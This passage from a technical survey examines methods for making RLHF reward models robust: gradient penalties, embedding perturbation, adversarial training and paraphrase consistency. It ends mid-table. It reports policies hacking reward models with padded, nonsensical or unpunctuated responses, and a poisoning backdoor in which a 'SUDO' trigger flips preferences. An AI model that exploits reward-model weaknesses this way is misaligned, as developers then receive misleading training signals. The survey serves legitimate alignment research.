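The discriminators so far were small networks trained from scratch or nearly so. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a full language model as the discriminator. Its method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate a stronger one, the teacher, when only the teacher's text is available. The discriminator learns to tell the teacher's responses from the student's, and its score serves as the student's reward.

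The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with a head that outputs one number. It trains on the Bradley-Terry loss with the teacher's response as the chosen one, so it is an ordinary reward model except that it keeps training. The student learns by GRPO, a version of the policy-gradient update from the first section. The method updates the student and the discriminator once each on every batch.

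The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and the students were open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Training used 200,000 chat prompts. GPT-4o rated the students' answers on four test sets. For a student with 7 billion parameters, the rating on chat prompts rose from 48.7 to 50.8, compared with 49.2 for fine-tuning on the teacher's responses alone. The teacher scored 51.7.

Neither the discriminator's loss nor the description of its architecture includes a Lipschitz constraint. Chi and colleagues stabilized training in other ways, mainly with a one-epoch warm-up before the student starts to learn from the discriminator's scores. During the warm-up, the student trains on the teacher's responses, and the discriminator trains to tell the student's responses from the teacher's. The table shows what happened to the 7-billion-parameter student when they removed part of the warm-up.

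| Training | Chat prompts | Other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| GAD with full warm-up | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| GAD, student not warmed up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| GAD, discriminator not warmed up | 49.0 | 47.7 |

Without its own warm-up, the discriminator guided the student so poorly that the student did worse than with plain fine-tuning. Chi and colleagues think that without the student's warm-up, the discriminator could tell the two models apart too easily early in training. The loss also mattered. For a student with 3 billion parameters, the Bradley-Terry loss gave 48.9 on chat prompts, compared with 47.9 for a cross-entropy loss, which classifies each response separately. This may be because the Bradley-Terry loss only compares responses to the same prompt, so the discriminator doesn't have to score responses to different prompts on one scale.

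Chi and colleagues also compared the co-trained discriminator with one they froze after training it for two epochs on a fine-tuned student's responses. A student trained against the frozen discriminator began to hack the reward after about 300 steps, writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens that looked nothing like the teacher's. With co-training, they saw no reward hacking over thousands of steps.

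A Lipschitz limit might not have prevented this hack, because padding a response can raise its score gradually, as described in the first section. Co-training lowers the scores of the long responses, because they appear in the discriminator's next batch as examples from the student.

The published results may look somewhat cleaner than the training runs were, because for each experiment Chi and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o rating among those whose responses had not become too long. Human raters did support the main result, preferring GAD's answer more than half the time and the rival's less than 30 percent of the time in almost all comparisons.

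Under GRPO, shrinking the reward model's scores doesn't shrink the update, because the standard form divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the four-response example from the first section, the standard deviation is 1.34, so response B's advantage of 2.2 becomes 1.64. It is still 1.64 if a developer first divides all the scores by 7.2. A very tight constraint on the reward model could even cause harm. If it brings all the scores in a group within 0.01 of one another, GRPO scales these tiny differences back up to full size, whether they reflect quality or noise.

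### Direct tests and what they would cost

A direct test of the proposal would train the same transformer reward model on the same preferences with and without a gradient penalty or spectral normalization, then train a policy against each version and have people judge the responses. No experiment in this section does this. InitialGAN compares the two methods, but on an LSTM that reads generated vectors. GAD uses a transformer but doesn't constrain it.

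Cost is one practical obstacle, especially for the gradient penalty, which puts the slope of the score into the loss. To lower the loss, training has to differentiate the slope again, this time with respect to the weights. Take a tiny network f(x) = a · φ(bx), where φ is the activation function. Its slope is s = a · b · φ′(bx), and if s is positive, the penalty (s − 1)² changes with the weight b at the rate

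2(s − 1) · a · [φ′(bx) + b · x · φ″(bx)]

The second derivative φ″ appears even in this one-unit network. In a large network, the program must store the whole backward pass that produced the slope and then backpropagate through it.

Activation functions can cause trouble at this step. ReLU has no second derivative at zero, which in principle could disrupt training, but Gulrajani and colleagues trained ReLU networks without difficulty. They couldn't train networks with ELU, a smoother function whose second derivative jumps at zero. Replacing ELU with a similar function that has no jump fixed the problem. Smoothness alone doesn't explain the failure, since ReLU is less smooth than ELU and worked. Transformers mostly use smooth activations, but some fast attention code supports only first derivatives, so a penalized reward model might have to use slower code.

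Updating a discriminator on one real and one generated text takes two forward and two backward passes. The penalty adds a forward and a backward pass on the blend, plus about two more passes to differentiate through those two. This roughly doubles the computation per update. With five discriminator updates per generator update, the discriminator needs about ten times as much computation as in a method that updates it once without a penalty. Gulrajani and colleagues found their method slower in wall-clock time than a standard image GAN. A frozen reward model requires the extra computation only once, before the policy starts training.

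Another way to estimate the slope is to score an input and a slightly shifted copy, then divide the difference in scores by the size of the shift. This takes less compute because it needs no second derivatives, but it measures the slope in only one direction, so the developer has to pick a direction in which the score changes quickly. Training on perturbed embeddings, covered in the next section, uses a similar idea.

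Spectral normalization takes very little computation. For each layer, one round of power iteration takes about as much work as passing one token forward and backward, and a training batch contains many thousands of tokens. The main drawback, described in the previous section, is that normalizing a pretrained network changes what it computes. Training on the preference data would have to correct the resulting errors as well as teach the network which responses people prefer.

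## Experiments with perturbed embeddings in reward model training

In embedding perturbation training, the network scores a text, then scores it again with its token embeddings shifted slightly in a direction that increases the training loss, and learns from both versions. The weight update treats the shift as fixed, so training needs only first derivatives, whereas a gradient penalty also needs second derivatives. Researchers first used the method on language models to make them more accurate when labeled data are scarce, and later to defend them against attacks. A 2026 study compared it with four other training methods on a reward model.

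### One training step

For a reward model trained on the Bradley-Terry loss, one step works as follows:

1. Look up the token embeddings of the prompt and both responses, and compute the loss.
2. Add a random shift to the embeddings, no longer than a chosen radius ε.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings, and move the shift one step in the direction that raises the loss.
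4. If the shift is now longer than ε, shorten it to length ε.
5. Compute the loss again on the shifted embeddings, and update the weights to lower the sum of the two losses.

Suppose a token has a two-number embedding, ε = 0.1, the random shift is (0.03, 0.04), the gradient points along (1, 0), and the step size is 0.1. The shift becomes (0.13, 0.04), which has length 0.136. Step 4 multiplies it by 0.1/0.136, which gives (0.096, 0.029). This shortening is the "projection" in projected gradient descent (PGD), the method's usual name.

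A second version of the method compares scores instead of losses. It looks for the shift that changes the score most and adds a penalty for the change:

penalty = λ · max (r(e + δ) − r(e))², over all shifts δ no longer than ε

where e stands for the embeddings. For small ε, the maximum is about ε²‖∇r(e)‖², so this version works like a gradient penalty with a target of 0. The random start matters here, because at δ = 0 the squared difference is zero and so is its gradient.

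The first version, based on the loss, constrains the slope less. Suppose a chosen response scores 1 point higher than a rejected one, and a shift in the worst direction reduces this gap by 5 points per unit of distance. With ε = 0.1, the worst shift reduces the gap to 0.5. The table compares this reward model with a flattened one and with one whose scores are all twice as large. For simplicity, the smoothness penalty applies to the gap and has weight 1.

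| Reward model | Gap | Slope of the gap | Ordinary loss | Total, loss version | Total, smoothness version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 5 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Flattened | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Doubled | 2 | 10 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 1.13 |

Flattening lowers both totals. Doubling every score doubles the slope but lowers the loss version's total more than flattening does, so the loss version limits the slope only relative to the score gap. That ratio matters to a policy, as the first section explained, but the loss version constrains it only weakly once a pair is well separated. If the gap is 8 and its slope is 40, the shifted embeddings still give a loss of only 0.02.

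### From SMART to robustness tests

In *SMART*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2019) applied the smoothness version to fine-tuning pretrained language models. They wanted to prevent the overfitting that can occur when a very large network is adapted to a small labeled dataset. For a classifier, their penalty measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the embeddings shift. For a network that outputs one number, as a reward model does, the penalty is the squared difference above. They describe it as essentially measuring the network's local Lipschitz continuity.

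SMART takes one gradient step from a random start and keeps every coordinate of the embedding shift within 0.00001 of zero. With BERT, an early pretrained transformer, it raised accuracy from 63.5 to 71.2 percent on RTE, a small dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and from 84.5 to 85.6 percent on MNLI, a much larger dataset for the same task. SMART also penalizes large changes in the network's predictions from one update to the next, so these gains can't be attributed to the smoothness penalty alone. Both gains were measured on ordinary test sentences, not on attacks.

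Zuo, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *ARCH*, use "adversarial regularization" for encouraging smooth predictions, which can improve accuracy on ordinary data, and "adversarial training" for defending against attacks. Their method is of the first kind, and it reuses each shift for several epochs instead of computing a new one every time. In translation experiments, this cut training time by up to 70 percent and matched or improved on SMART's quality. They also discuss an earlier method that shifts embeddings at random, without a gradient step, and sometimes matches SMART, so the gain in accuracy doesn't seem to require finding the worst direction precisely.

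A smoother network might also resist attacks, but the evidence from text classifiers is discouraging. In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) trained BERT to classify movie reviews as positive or negative, then ran four attacks that replace words until the prediction changes. The table gives the attacks' average success rate (lower is better) and the accuracy on unaltered reviews from IMDB, a dataset of long reviews.

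| Training | Attack success, IMDB | Attack success, short reviews | Accuracy, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.8% | 62.0% | 93.49% |
| Embedding shifts, loss version | 66.2% | 60.5% | 93.80% |
| Embedding shifts, smoothness version | 71.4% | 61.5% | 93.24% |
| Word replacements from a language model | 49.2% | 57.2% | 92.70% |

The embedding methods barely changed the attack success rate on short reviews, and on long ones they left the classifier easier to attack than ordinary training did. Training on replaced words protected the classifier better but lowered its accuracy somewhat. It was also much slower, taking about 1,500 minutes on IMDB, compared with 79 for ordinary training and about 160 for either embedding method. Altinisik and colleagues conclude that embedding shifts are best for accuracy and that robustness requires training on changes to the text itself.

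### Five training methods on one reward model

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, ran the most direct comparison for reward models. They started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open chat model with 3 billion parameters, replaced its output layer with a head that gives one score, and trained it on two public preference datasets. One reward model learned from the Bradley-Terry loss alone. The others each added one of five methods:

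- embedding perturbation, in the loss version, with a single gradient step
- simple edits, such as misspelling, duplicating or deleting words
- token swaps that the reward model's own gradient suggests will raise the score
- insertion of an unrelated sentence
- paraphrases, with a penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently (the next section covers this kind of training)

For edits, swaps and insertions, training makes one change to each response and adds the penalty

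w · max(0, r(changed) − r(original))²

If a change raises the score by 0.3, the penalty is 0.09w, and if it lowers the score, there is no penalty. This penalty is a one-sided smoothness constraint on actual text, and it is closer to a Lipschitz limit in edit distance than embedding perturbation is. However, it covers only one altered version of a response at a time, out of an enormous number of possible edits.

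The attacks used 100 prompts from the RewardBench 2 benchmark, each with one good response and three worse ones. An attack edits a worse response until it outscores the good one, for at most 512 rounds of edits. The measures are the share of attacks that succeed and the average number of edits needed, with a failed attack counted as 512. Sentence-insertion attacks instead add an unrelated sentence to the good response and succeed if its score rises at all.

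Tamber and colleagues trained with each method at three strengths. The medium strength is the one with the lowest loss on held-out preference pairs. The table shows the medium-strength results, with the average number of edits in parentheses. In the third attack, another language model proposes replacement words that fit the context.

| Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentence |
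|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Embedding perturbation | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% |
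| Combination | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

The combination includes every method except paraphrases, which Tamber and colleagues left out because they added little robustness.

Embedding perturbation forced gradient-guided swap attacks to make about 30 percent more edits on average, but it stopped only 8 more of the 300 attacks than plain training did. Training on swaps stopped 81 more than plain training, and combining the two methods stopped 92 more. Even training on inserted sentences, which are quite unlike swaps, protected against swaps about as well as embedding perturbation did.

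Increasing the radius ε only slightly reduced the success rate of gradient-guided swaps. At the three strengths, ε was about 0.00003, 0.00012 and 0.0005, and the swaps succeeded 94.0, 92.7 and 91.3 percent of the time. The strongest training on swaps reduced the rate to 42.0 percent. One likely reason for the difference is that such small shifts in the embeddings never turn one token into another, as explained earlier.

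Tamber and colleagues also calculated rank correlations between training strength and the reward model's robustness. A value of 1 would mean that robustness rises with every increase in strength. Positive numbers in the first three columns of the table below mean that attacks needed more edits as training got stronger, and negative numbers in the last column mean that fewer insertions succeeded.

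| Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding perturbation | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Simple edits | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.67 | −0.17 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.72 | −0.28 |
| Inserted sentences | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.43 | −0.42 |
| Paraphrases | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.09 | −0.03 |

Embedding perturbation had only a weak effect on edits and swaps and no useful effect on inserted sentences. Insertions succeeded 2.33 percent of the time against the plain reward model, and 3.97, 1.99 and 4.01 percent of the time at the three perturbation strengths. These rates are low enough that the differences may be noise. The weak result may be partly specific to this reward model, because in the study's search models, which score how relevant a passage is to a query, the correlation for gradient-guided swaps was higher,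 at 0.62 for one type and 0.38 for another.

Embedding perturbation didn't harm the reward model's judgments. The model's loss on held-out preference pairs fell from 0.184 to 0.174, and its average accuracy on two benchmarks stayed at 63.3 percent. This agrees with results from text classifiers. All five methods reduced the held-out loss by a similar amount, so the improvement isn't specific to embedding perturbation.

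### What the attack success rates measure

The success rates in the first of these tables are high partly because the attack searches for a long time. Tamber and colleagues tested a text-search model trained on simple edits. A shorter attack that tried fewer alternatives succeeded 9 percent of the time, while the full attack succeeded 78 percent of the time. A reward model that seems robust in a short test may therefore fail in a longer one.

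At medium training strength, language-model swaps succeeded at least 96 percent of the time whatever the training method. The lowest rate for any method at any strength was 89.7 percent, after the strongest training on gradient-guided swaps. Some of these successes may not be reward model errors. The attack replaces words with others that fit the context, and after dozens of replacements the response may say something different and perhaps better. Tamber and colleagues raise this possibility for single swaps, which may leave the text valid.

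More data and larger models don't reliably solve the problem either. Tamber and colleagues attacked three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which were trained on 26 million preference pairs and, as far as they know, not trained to resist attacks. Gradient-guided swaps succeeded 86.3 percent of the time against the 1-billion-parameter model, 68.3 percent against the 3-billion model and 88.0 percent against the 8-billion model.

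These attacks try many alternatives at every round for a single response. A policy in training can't search any one prompt so deeply. In the training that Tamber and colleagues ran, it wrote 4 responses to each prompt and passed through the prompts once. It gains most from weaknesses that recur across many prompts. A reward model could therefore fail under nearly every attack and still be hard for a policy to exploit, or the reverse.

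### Policy training with the combined recipe

Tamber and colleagues tested policy training with a plain reward model and two reward models trained with the combination, one at medium and one at high strength. They trained Llama chat models with 3 and 8 billion parameters against reward models of the same size, with β at 0.01 or 0.02. Before training, they scored the starting policy's responses and rescaled each reward model so that these scores had the same average and spread. This kept a reward model from gaining an advantage merely by giving smaller scores.

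The policies trained against the combination tended to drift less from their starting point, measured by KL divergence per token. The high-strength reward model produced the least drift and the plain one the most. Less drift is consistent with less reward hacking, but a policy can also drift less because it learns less.

Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, then compared the responses of the 8-billion-parameter policies on 1,774 prompts, with each pair presented in both orders. The table shows how the policies trained on the combination performed against the policy trained on the plain reward model.

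| β | Strength of the combination | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Medium | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
| 0.01 | High | 46.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% |
| 0.02 | Medium | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% |
| 0.02 | High | 45.8% | 15.3% | 38.9% |

All four advantages are statistically significant but small. They average 0.07 at β = 0.01 and 0.10 at β = 0.02 on the judge's scale of −2 to 2. The significance test compares judge scores on the same prompts, so it doesn't measure how much the result would vary if the training runs were repeated.

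Some of the advantage could come from better accuracy rather than robustness. The medium-strength reward model with 8 billion parameters averaged 67.8 percent on two benchmarks, against 66.9 percent for the plain model. However, the high-strength model averaged only 67.1 percent and had a slightly worse held-out loss than the plain model, yet its policy did just as well. Tamber and colleagues take this as a sign that robustness brings benefits that accuracy tests don't capture, which is reasonable, though the differences are slight.

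The measured advantage was slightly larger at β = 0.02 than at 0.01, which fits the reward hacking explanation less well. A weaker KL penalty leaves a policy freer to exploit errors, so robustness should matter more at 0.01. The experiment also didn't reach the point where hacking ruins a policy. The policy trained on the plain reward model still beat the untrained chat model, 55.5 to 39.2 percent at β = 0.01.

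For a Lipschitz constraint, the main limitation is that Tamber and colleagues trained policies only against a reward model that combined embedding perturbation with simple edits, gradient-guided swaps and inserted sentences. They did not train policies against a reward model that used embedding perturbation alone, or one that used only the other methods. The attack results suggest that training on altered text supplied most of the robustness, so the win rates are weak evidence for smoothness in embedding space. Even a test of embedding perturbation alone would have used the loss version, and SMART's smoothness penalty might behave differently.

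### Training on exploits that a policy finds

A developer can also let a policy search for the reward model's errors and then train the reward model on the examples it finds. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) call their version Adv-RM in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. It has no smoothness term and no limit on the size of a change, so it tests how much training examples alone can protect a reward model.

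Adv-RM uses reinforcement learning to train an adversarial policy to write responses that the target reward model scores above the average ordinary response but a second reward model scores very low. Bukharin and colleagues keep only the responses on which the two models disagree far more than usual. They pair each one with an ordinary response marked as chosen and add about 1,000 such pairs to the preference data. Then they train a new reward model from scratch and repeat the process. After two rounds, adversarial training no longer produced successful exploits.

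The filter is necessary because disagreement is a useful signal only when it is large. In a simulated setting where a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judgment, the correlation between disagreement and that model's scores was −0.05 for ordinary responses and −0.70 for the adversarial policy's responses. Subtracting disagreement from the reward during policy training, as some earlier methods do, would therefore mostly add noise while the policy still writes ordinary text.

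Bukharin and colleagues also tested the attack on three large public reward models. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the exploit above an ordinary response but the judge preferred the ordinary one. According to human judges, it succeeded 100 percent of the time against Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83 percent against Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79 percent against Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. TextFooler, the word-swapping attack described earlier, succeeded between 13 and 20 percent of the time. These figures are based on about 50 responses per method. The exploits differed between models and included nonsense in the middle of a long answer and text without punctuation. Most did not transfer between models.

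The rates for small edits aren't directly comparable to the 95 percent that Tamber and colleagues measured, because the two studies use different criteria. Tamber and colleagues assume that an edited response stays worse than the good one, and they search for longer. Bukharin and colleagues check with a judge, and found that slight rewordings rarely made the reward model and the judge disagree. Resisting a few word swaps doesn't protect a reward model from responses written from scratch.

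Language models used as judges can miss exploits too. For the 70-billion-parameter reward model, people counted 83 percent of the attacks as successful, while DeepSeek-R1 counted 71 percent and Llama 405B only 24 percent. This is a reason for caution about the policy comparison by Tamber and colleagues, which relied on a single language model as judge. A newer judge may do better, but nobody checked the judge in that experiment against people.

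Adv-RM had a clearer effect on policy training than the combined recipe, though the two studies measured different things. With real preference data, policies trained against the Adv-RM reward model stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary one. In the simulated setting, scores from the stand-in for human judgment hardly fell late in training. Peak quality improved only slightly, so the main benefit was that training could continue longer without the policy getting worse. The reward model was also slightly more accurate on RewardBench, an earlier version of the benchmark above, at 84.0 percent against 83.3.

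RRM, a simpler method developed by Liu and colleagues, came fairly close to Adv-RM. It adds responses to unrelated prompts as further examples for the reward model and doesn't use an adversarial policy. Bukharin and colleagues call RRM a strong baseline and suggest using both methods, although training with Adv-RM was more stable.

Adding about 1,000 exploits gave the best policies. Adding more made them worse, probably because the exploits resemble one another and the reward model overfits to them. The method took 672 GPU hours with two rounds, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Its largest weakness is that it misses errors both reward models share, since it searches for disagreement between them. The finding that two rounds were enough applies only to exploits that this search can find.

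Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, keep the reward model frozen. A "hacker" policy looks for its weaknesses while a second network, the auditor, learns to recognize exploits from the reward model's internal representations. They report that an auditor trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others. This result concerns detection across kinds of task, whereas the weak transfer that Bukharin and colleagues found in Adv-RM concerned whether exploits for one reward model worked on another.

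## Experiments that make scores consistent across rewordings, positions and scale

Measuring closeness by small shifts of an embedding came from work on images. Two texts can also be close because one rewords the other or extends it by one token, and researchers have trained reward models to give similar scores in both cases. Other work limits how large the scores can get, without relying on closeness.

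### The same answer in other words

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters the response pairs of RewardBench in 28 ways that should leave the ranking unchanged. Some follow a template, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Others imitate everyday noise, with typos, paraphrases by a language model, or five rounds of translation into Spanish and back. The rest are specific to one subject, such as renaming the variables in a program. Most alterations apply to both responses in a pair, so a reward model may lower both scores for bad style without losing accuracy.

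Wu and colleagues tested ten leading reward models, three of which generate a verdict instead of a score. All lost accuracy, in many cases falling below chance. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solution's answer is always in a LaTeX box and the wrong one's is always under an "# Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats could reduce accuracy from above 95 percent to 73 percent, so part of the original accuracy came from recognizing the format.

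To make a reward model more consistent, Wu and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct paraphrase each training response y into ỹ and trained on

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

where s is the grade that people gave the response and α is 10. (The training data, HelpSteer2, grade each response separately, so the Bradley-Terry loss isn't needed.) Suppose the grade is 3, and the reward model gives the original 3.2 and the paraphrase 2.2. The first term is 0.04 and the penalty is 10. For comparison, they trained another reward model that treats the paraphrase as an extra example with the same grade, which in this case would add only 0.64.

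The penalty limits the difference between scores rather than the slope, so a given difference incurs the same penalty whether the paraphrase changes two words or all of them. The table gives accuracy on the original pairs and on the altered ones, averaged over all alterations.

| Test set | Training | Original | Altered | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Standard | 93.6% | 78.3% | 15.3 |
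| Chat | Extra examples | 93.0% | 80.8% | 12.2 |
| Chat | Penalty | 90.5% | 82.6% | 7.9 |
| Hard chat | Standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 |
| Hard chat | Extra examples | 67.5% | 54.6% | 12.9 |
| Hard chat | Penalty | 66.4% | 57.7% | 8.7 |
| Safety | Standard | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 |
| Safety | Extra examples | 79.8% | 72.6% | 7.2 |
| Safety | Penalty | 78.9% | 73.1% | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | Standard | 86.6% | 65.9% | 20.7 |
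| Reasoning | Extra examples | 85.2% | 67.0% | 18.2 |
| Reasoning | Penalty | 84.9% | 69.1% | 15.8 |

The penalty shrinks the drop in accuracy from original to altered pairs in every category, but a reward model can also shrink it by doing worse on the original pairs. On hard chat, the penalty cut the drop by about 8 points, and more than half of that came from lower accuracy on the original pairs. On safety, the penalized model was worse on both versions, so its smaller drop isn't an improvement. Accuracy on altered pairs did rise for chat (4.3 points), hard chat (3.6) and reasoning (3.2). Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on altered pairs is the better guide to quality because reward models may have overfitted to the original benchmark.

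Training on paraphrases helped more with other alterations than with paraphrases. On reasoning pairs, the drop caused by other alterations fell from 21.9 to 16.6 points, while the drop caused by paraphrasing rose slightly, from 4.9 to 5.5. Tamber and colleagues found that paraphrase training adds little robustness to attack. Both results can be right, because reWordBench applies the same alterations to every reward model, while an attack searches for the weaknesses of one model.

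Wu and colleagues also used the penalized reward model to improve a chat model's answers. They sampled 64 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. In a second test, they fine-tuned the chat model on the answers chosen this way. The penalized reward model led to better answers than the standard one in every setting, with its answers winning up to 59 percent of comparisons.

Choosing among 64 samples puts much less pressure on a reward model than policy training does. It can make a given answer at most 64 times as likely, whereas the optimal policy in the first section's example raised the odds of a rare response by a factor of 485 million. The fine-tuning ran for a single round, so no later round could build on the answers that had scored well. The judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, also wrote the training paraphrases and may favor answers in its own style.

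### Rewordings that reverse a preference

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) concerns a more specific failure. A reward model ranks a pair correctly, someone changes the pair in a way that wouldn't change people's preference, and the reward model reverses its ranking. The experiments produce such reversals by three methods:

- **Guided paraphrase.** The method finds the tokens whose embeddings have the largest score gradient and asks GPT-4o to reword the text at those places. It repeats this until the ranking flips.
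- **Added phrases.** The better response gets a warning that it may be harmful, and the worse one gets a note that it is helpful and safe.
- **Backdoors.** Someone has poisoned the training data so that a trigger word in the prompt, such as "SUDO", reverses the ranking.

Guided paraphrase relies on the same gradient that a gradient penalty shrinks, so the search might be less effective against a penalized reward model. The backdoor is a security problem more than a reward hacking problem, since a policy writes only the response and can't put a trigger in the prompt.

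It is debatable whether the changes preserve meaning. In one example, a sympathetic reply to someone who drinks under stress becomes "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to for unwinding", which has a different tone. A reader might also reasonably mark down a correct answer that includes a false warning. Some of the reversals may therefore be defensible.

The proposed correction uses a sparse autoencoder and leaves the reward model's weights unchanged. The autoencoder is a network that represents a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The method first identifies features that are much more active on altered texts than on unaltered ones. When the reward model scores a new response, the method rebuilds the hidden state from the features, multiplying the identified ones by a factor η that is zero or negative. Setting η = 0 removes them, and η =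 −1 makes them push the score in the opposite direction. The rebuilt state is never an exact copy, so scores of ordinary responses can also shift slightly. A second version learns how much to correct each response instead of applying the same factor to all.

According to the paper, both versions greatly reduce wrong preferences on harmlessness and hallucination benchmarks while keeping performance on ordinary pairs. The correction removes particular causes of error, but only those that the altered texts trigger, and it doesn't limit a slope, a difference or a magnitude. During training, a policy could shift to features that none of those texts activated, and benchmarks with fixed responses can't test for that.

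### Neighboring positions in one response

A transformer reward model computes a score at every token, but standard training uses only the last one. The earlier scores are close to noise. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained reward models so that the score at each token predicts the final score, given the text so far. He calls the method temporally coherent reward modeling. It adds two penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss, a smoothness penalty

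Σₖ (rₖ₋₁ − SG[rₖ])²

and a lookahead penalty that compares each score with the final one in the same way. Here rₖ is the score after token k, and SG stands for stop-gradient, which tells the training program to treat a quantity as a fixed number. The earlier score moves towards the later one, and the penalty doesn't pull the later score back.

Suppose two responses share their first token, the second token decides which is better, and the final scores are 4 and 0. With the stop-gradient, the scores after the second token settle at 4 and 0, and the shared first score settles at their average, 2. Without it, and with the final scores held fixed, each score after the second token is pulled toward both of its neighbors and settles halfway between them, at 3 and 1. The score would then make only half of its full change at the decisive token.

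Scores that behave as in the first case form a martingale, a sequence that can jump but whose expected next value always equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Nikulkov proves that minimizing the smoothness penalty backwards from the last token gives such a sequence.

This kind of smoothness allows sharp score changes where the text warrants them. In one example, a reward model scores a list of Fibonacci numbers that has 10 where 8 should be. The score drops sharply at the 10 and partly recovers as correct numbers follow. A Lipschitz limit in edit distance would restrict that drop, as it would for the wrong digit discussed earlier.

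Nikulkov trained reward models of several sizes on 90 percent of a public set of 80,000 preference pairs and tested them on the rest. In the table, middle accuracy is how often the reward model picks the better response after reading the first half of each. The jump is the average squared difference between neighboring scores.

| Base model | Training | Final accuracy | Middle accuracy | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
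| Qwen3 0.6B | Standard | 83.9% | 48.0% | 5.35 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Coherent | 84.2% | 63.5% | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Standard | 92.6% | 51.1% | 9.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Coherent | 92.5% | 84.7% | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 32B | Standard | 93.5% | 60.1% | 0.99 |
| Qwen3 32B | Coherent | 93.6% | 88.9% | 0.01 |

With the smoothness penalty alone at weight 0.1, the token-to-token jump for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 7.98 to 0.05, while final accuracy fell from 92.6 to 92.4 percent. At weight 10, final accuracy was 87.3 percent. The penalty can therefore remove nearly all of a reward model's token-to-token noise with almost no loss of accuracy, as long as it doesn't dominate the training loss.

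The penalties limit score differences between positions in one response, but they don't directly limit the difference between two responses. Because of the stop-gradient, they also don't act directly on the final score, which is the only one used as the policy's reward. In the first section's invented example, response B could still end at 4.8 and response A at 1.2.

Nikulkov trained policies against these reward models using PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that also trains a value model to predict the final score from a partial response. A coherent reward model already does this, so it can fill both roles. In one comparison, it served as the reward model and, with a small trainable add-on, as the value model. A language model judged the resulting policy better than one from standard training about as often as worse (33.7 versus 34.3 percent of cases). With a frozen reward model in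 both roles, peak memory fell by 27 percent, time per step by 19 percent and the policy's KL divergence by 26 percent, while scores from a validation reward model stayed about the same. The lower divergence could reflect less reward hacking, but Nikulkov changed the value model as well as the reward model and didn't test for hacking.

### The size of the scores

The Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between two scores widens, so training can push scores to extremes. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) trace over-optimization to this tendency. Each score is the dot product of a weight vector and a hidden state, so a reward model can widen the gaps by making some hidden states much longer than others. They found that these lengths become unstable on unfamiliar text. Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization,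 adds a penalty with weight λ that keeps the scores in each batch centered on zero and discourages very large ones.

They tested it in four scenarios, which differ in what the reward model has seen in training.

| Scenario | Prompts | Models that wrote the responses |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain | Seen | Seen |
| Prompt-disjoint | New | Seen |
| Response-disjoint | Seen | New |
| Mutual-disjoint | New | New |

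Hong and colleagues used a separate reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgment and measured how well each trained reward model's ranking agreed with it (1 is perfect agreement). The plain reward model's agreement was 0.705 on new prompts and 0.587 when the responses also came from new models. Unfamiliar writing styles were therefore a serious problem, and a policy in training keeps producing them. The regularized reward model agreed best with ArmoRM in all four scenarios. Normalizing the size of the scores performed poorly in all four, which they take as a sign that the length of the hidden state carries some useful information.

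They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against each reward model using RLOO, a policy-gradient method much like the update in the first section. ArmoRM's scores stopped improving in the second half of training for the policy trained on the plain reward model, but kept rising for the other policy. This is direct evidence from policy training, though the judge is itself a reward model.

Hong and colleagues also applied the penalty to a larger reward model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, and tested it on RM-Bench. The better response has the more attractive style in that benchmark's easy pairs, and the worse response has it in the hard pairs.

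| λ | Hard pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
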